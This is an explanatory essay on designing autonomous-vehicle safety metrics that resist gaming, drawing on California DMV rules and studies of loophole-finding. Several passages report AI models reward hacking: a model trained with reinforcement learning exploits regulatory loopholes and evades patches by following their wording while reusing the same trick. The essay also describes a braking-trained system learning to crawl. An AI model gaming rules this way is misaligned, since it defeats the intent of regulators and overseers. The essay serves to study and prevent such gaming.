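1. *State the goal and the harms the metric doesn't record.* Agencies already publish reasons for their rules. Manheim proposes that designers also list what their measurements leave out.
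2. *List every term the reporting company interprets.* San Francisco did this by hand for several terms in California's draft, and researchers have used a language model to do it for Greek laws.
3. *Train a simple system in simulation on the draft metric alone, and inspect what it does.* Researchers have done something close to this with old versions of real rules. For agencies it is still a proposal.
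4. *Compare its score with outcomes left out of training.* Researchers have done this for driving benchmarks.
5. *Revise the draft and repeat.* Researchers have tried this only in simulation.
6. *Set a review date and the sign that would trigger an earlier revision.* Manheim recommends both. The federal crash-reporting order has an end date, but agreeing on a warning sign in advance is a proposal.

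### Goals and loose terms

An agency could begin by writing down how a company's cars should improve when its number does. For hard braking, the cars might detect people and obstacles earlier, or they might brake less often for no reason. California's DMV and San Francisco seem to have wanted different improvements. Manheim warns that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric, and suggests settling the goal before choosing a number.

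The agency's staff can then list ways a company could improve the number that would make the sentence false, an exercise Manheim calls *pre-gaming*. For California's braking count, the list would include braking just below 5 m/s² and driving more on slow streets. Pre-gaming takes little effort, but it catches only the tricks that the participants can think of. Manheim also warns against banning each trick by dictating methods, because that leaves companies less room to find better methods.

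A language model can speed up the search for loose terms. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, about 16 per law. Vague phrases such as "appropriate measures" made up 45 percent. The next largest group left details to future ministerial decisions. A lawyer still has to decide which flags matter. For a metric, a good test is whether two honest companies with identical driving logs could report different numbers.

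An agency can leave thresholds open until it finishes testing. San Francisco's county transportation authority made a similar suggestion for standards it wanted in an earlier California draft, asking the DMV to use placeholders and settle the figures with the people affected (SFCTA, 2024). An agency could publish a braking rule with a blank in place of 5 m/s², test several values, and release the results along with its choice.

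### Searching a draft for loopholes

Tax law is a good place to try automated searches for loopholes, because governments have a record of real ones to check the results against. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected company and tax rules from several countries into code. A program then generated many ways for a multinational to arrange its subsidiaries and patents. The researchers compared plans that earned the same revenue from customers, which would have had nearly equal after-tax profits under neutral rules. Some plans were far more profitable than others, and the best relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law. Both were part of the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme companies used from about 2000 to 2020.

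The researchers knew about the scheme when they chose the rules, so finding it again is a weak test. But their comparison would suit a driving metric. An agency could simulate many equally safe driving styles and compare their scores. Large differences would suggest that the metric rewards something besides safety.

Translating law into code takes a lot of expert work, but language models can work from the text. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal for each of 36 known US tax schemes, but not the scheme itself. The models proposed 72 schemes, and an expert judged that 18 would work.

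One of the 18 appears to be new. In it, a shared investment fund places two opposite bets and passes much of the loss to one taxpayer. The other members then put in more money before the fund takes the gain, so most of the gain goes to them.

Models were worse at rejecting bad schemes. The researchers altered each of the 36 schemes so that it couldn't work, then asked newer models whether it was at least arguable. The three reasoning models accepted between 12 and 20, though they should have accepted none. An agency that used such a model to check its findings would get many false alarms.

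Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether models could find flaws that lawyers had planted in real legislation. In one case, the lawyers narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct people would expect to be illegal. The best of six models found the planted flaws 10 percent of the time. Current models are much stronger than any in these two studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what a search would find today. An agency can still use the method by planting a flaw in its own draft before running a search. If the search misses that flaw, finding no others is weak evidence that the rest of the draft is sound.

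The closest trial of step 3 used reinforcement learning. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 real sets of rules and removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. A language model wrote plans for doing well under the old rules, and a second model simulated and scored the results. Training then made the first model more likely to write high-scoring plans, though nobody told it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system added a patch to the rules and continued.

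The plans exploited 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. For airline tickets, one plan matched nine of ten amendments. The plan was to book a connecting flight and leave at the stopover, with only hand luggage because checked bags would go on to the final destination.

Those loopholes were public knowledge, so the model's training data may have included some of them. But the model also found 52 percent of the loopholes planted in 20 invented sets of rules, which is better evidence that it can find flaws in a new draft.

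The case for using reinforcement learning is weaker. When the researchers asked the untrained model for the same number of plans, it found 54 percent of the loopholes in the real rules and 44 percent in the invented ones. On versions of the invented rules rewritten as fiction, it outperformed the trained model, 61 percent to 52 percent. An agency with little computing power could therefore start by generating many plans with an untrained model, and train a model only for its most important rules.

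When Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100, scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes despite patches to the rules. Some later plans followed the wording of a patch while using the same underlying trick. Making penalties up to 20 times larger mainly delayed the first success. An agency that revises its draft until a search finds no loopholes might never finish. It could instead stop when the remaining loopholes do little harm to the outcomes it left out of training.

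These experiments took place in simulations run by a language model, and Liu and colleagues want human experts to check any loophole before an agency acts on it.

### A braking metric in two rounds

This example redesigns California's braking count. The numbers are invented, and arithmetic takes the place of a trained system.

The existing count omits slow streets, and a car that brakes at 4.9 m/s² adds nothing to it even if it hits something. The first redesign covers all roads and has no threshold. Whenever a car brakes for an object or hits one, the company adds up:

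- 1 point for each m/s² of peak braking, averaged over half a second
- 1 point for each metre by which the remaining distance falls short of 2 metres
- 10 points for each m/s of speed at impact

In the earlier scene, a car travelling at 35 mph detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Braking at 4.9 m/s² and hitting the obstacle at 7 m/s now incurs a penalty of about 77 points. The lowest penalty at that speed is 6.8 points, for braking at 6.8 m/s² and stopping exactly 2 metres short of the obstacle. Pulsing the brakes doesn't lower the penalty, because the measure averages the braking rate. If the car detects the obstacle at 25 metres instead, the lowest penalty falls to 5.3 points, so the measure rewards earlier detection.

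It rewards slow driving even more. With 20 metres of warning, a car at speed v (in m/s) needs a braking rate of v²/36 to stop with 2 metres left, so halving the speed cuts the penalty by three quarters. At 5 mph, the penalty is only 0.14 points. A system trained on this measure alone would learn to crawl, much as stopping early raised the driving score in CARLA. The agency would see the problem immediately in trip times, which it left out of training, because each kilometre would take over seven minutes instead of about one.

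The second round adds a measure of obstruction. The company counts 1 point for every 10 seconds by which the car takes longer than normal traffic to cover a kilometre. If the car meets one such obstacle per kilometre and traffic normally moves at 35 mph, the total per kilometre is

C = v²/36 + (1000/v − 64)/10

| Speed | Braking points | Obstruction points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 0.1 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
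| 10 mph | 0.6 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| 20 mph | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| 27 mph | 4.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 35 mph | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |

Crawling is now the worst choice in the table, and the best speed is about 27 mph. Better detection still lowers the total, to 4.3 points with 30 metres of warning, and raises the best speed to about 32 mph.

The result depends heavily on the price of delay. With 20 metres of warning, doubling that price would raise the best speed to 34 mph, and halving it would lower it to 22 mph. An agency could therefore influence how fast cars drive near pedestrians while thinking it is only setting a reporting formula.

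The system would probably exploit swerving next. A car that passes a cyclist at 35 mph with 20 centimetres to spare doesn't brake, hit anything or delay anyone, so it gets no penalty points. The agency would notice this if its simulator also recorded how close the car came to people outside it, and a third round could add a penalty for passing too closely. After that, the easiest gains might come from choosing roads with fewer obstacles. The measure also depends on the car's own sensors, so an object the software never recognizes may leave no record unless the car hits it.

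Replacing a threshold with a graded measure doesn't always help. *When the Score Becomes the Target* replaced a pass-or-fail comfort test with three graded versions. The optimized version of DiffusionDrive kept its higher score under all three, despite its wobbly plans, because the simulator still smoothed the plans before scoring them. The study recommends rechecking the whole scoring process after a revision, including the parts that haven't changed.

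### Manheim's strategies and their costs

Manheim describes four main strategies for making a metric harder to game. The table applies them to the redesigned braking measure.

| Strategy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Keep the weights private | Companies don't know what to improve, and the secret may leak |
| Randomization | Draw the weights by lot each year | Companies can't predict the reward for honest work |
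| Diversification | Add obstruction and passing distance | Each new measure has its own loopholes |
| Specification after the fact | Collect six measures, then drop any that companies gamed | Feedback comes late, and officials could favour a company |

The second round of the redesign diversified the metric by adding measures. A formula that omits obstruction gives it a weight of zero. Manheim argues that adding even a rough measure of something omitted can reduce the pressure to sacrifice it. But adding measures doesn't help much when one trick improves all of them. For example, choosing empty roads would reduce braking, obstruction and close passes at the same time.

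Randomization is probably less effective at preventing gaming by a learned system than by people. Suppose an agency publishes the average of two measures drawn at random from five. An improvement in one measure counts only 40 percent of the time, whether it is honest or the result of a trick. A company can also train its system on the average of all five measures, which gives the best expected score.

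*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) recommends that agencies randomize their inspections instead of their rules. The paper simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error how close to a legal limit to operate. Under a fixed, machine-readable rule, 41.1 percent of firms ended up just inside the limit. When the regulator could revise the limit and the audit rate, the share barely changed, at 40.9 percent. Adding randomized audits and a check on actual harm lowered it to 38.0 percent and left harm 12 percent lower than under the fixed rule, without raising the expected number of audits.

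Without the check on harm, nearly all of the reduction in harm disappeared, whereas removing the randomization made little difference. The simulation assumes the firms' costs and habits, so it can't predict how real companies would behave. But it does show that revising a rule may not be enough when companies keep learning.

Secrecy can be partial. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) applies a theoretical model to bank stress tests. In the model, a regulator reveals just enough for banks to choose suitable levels of risk without failing the test. But secrecy works badly for a metric that companies must calculate, because they can't count events under a definition they haven't seen.

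Choosing the metric afterwards is easier if companies have to keep their raw logs. The agency can then calculate a new metric from driving recorded before any company had a chance to train its system to score well on it.

Manheim also suggests using human judgement or setting a limit instead of rewarding every improvement. Experts could watch a sample of hard stops and judge whether the car reacted late, but this is expensive, and companies might learn what impresses the experts. Companies may also treat limits as targets. Manheim reports that when airlines had to log crews' working hours, they tried to keep crews as close as possible to the legal maximum.

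### When to revise early

California required disengagement reports for more than eleven years, although critics had attacked the metric long before the requirement ended. A fixed review date would have made the DMV defend or replace the metric sooner.

A good warning sign compares the metric with something companies can't easily improve by the same trick. For the redesigned braking measure, an agency could start an early review if a company's points per mile halve within a year but its injury crashes don't fall.

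At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would have about 136 injury crashes a year. If safety and mileage stayed the same, two yearly totals would usually be within about 25 percent of each other, so a halving of injury crashes would be obvious. A fleet with five crashes a year has too few for this comparison. For small fleets, the agency could instead check a random sample of video for close passes.

### The costs of testing and revision

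Expert time may be a bigger obstacle than computing. The entire simulation by He ran in about ten minutes. A realistic driving simulation needs far more computing, but the software can be free, as CARLA is. Each of the 36 tax schemes took at least nine hours of expert work to write out and verify. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour, which would put the whole set above $300,000. Sadler and Sherburn report that their lawyers typically spent 3 to 10 hours on each planted flaw. An agency that tests a driving metric will need engineers as well as lawyers, and it will have to compete with car companies to hire those engineers.

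Even good staff will have to work with simulators that miss some real behaviour. Finding a loophole with a crude simulator is still useful, because an engineer can check whether a real car could exploit it. Finding no loophole is much weaker evidence. Testing the draft metric with two vehicle controllers would help, since changing the controller turned some planners' gains into losses.

Frequent revision also makes the law less certain. Companies plan their products years ahead, and a car that complied last year may not comply under a new formula. He proposes that a bad result on a harm check should lead to a review or closer inspection, and to automatic liability only if the law explicitly allows it. Companies would receive reasons for the decision and could contest it. An agency could also keep permit limits fixed for several years while it revises the measures it uses only for monitoring.

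The California DMV's latest revision took about a year and included three public comment periods. The last two lasted only 15 days each, which is probably too short for outsiders to train a system on the new wording and study the results. Releasing the agency's simulator with the first draft would give them more time. Haste can also cause simple mistakes. The DMV decided to delete the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, but staff preparing the final explanation found that it was still there.

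Changing a definition breaks the data series. California's new monthly reports were due to begin about nine months after the old ones ended, so the two don't overlap. A year of overlap would have shown how the old and new counts relate. If a fleet had 200 events under the old definition and 500 under the new one, an analyst could multiply the older figures by 2.5. But that ratio would become unreliable once companies trained on the new definition, so it is safer to keep the raw logs and recalculate the old count from them.

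The companies that report the numbers also help define them. California's DMV accepted their case against disengagement reports, and it changed its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants after the industry commented that the draft didn't match industry standards. Some of these changes made the rules clearer. Privacy advocates, consumer groups and local transport agencies also attended the June 2025 hearing, according to the DMV.

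A company knows much more than the agency about how its software would respond to a new definition, and it has little reason to point out a loophole it could use. The agency can reduce that advantage by running every proposed wording, including its own, through the same loophole search and publishing the results before it decides.
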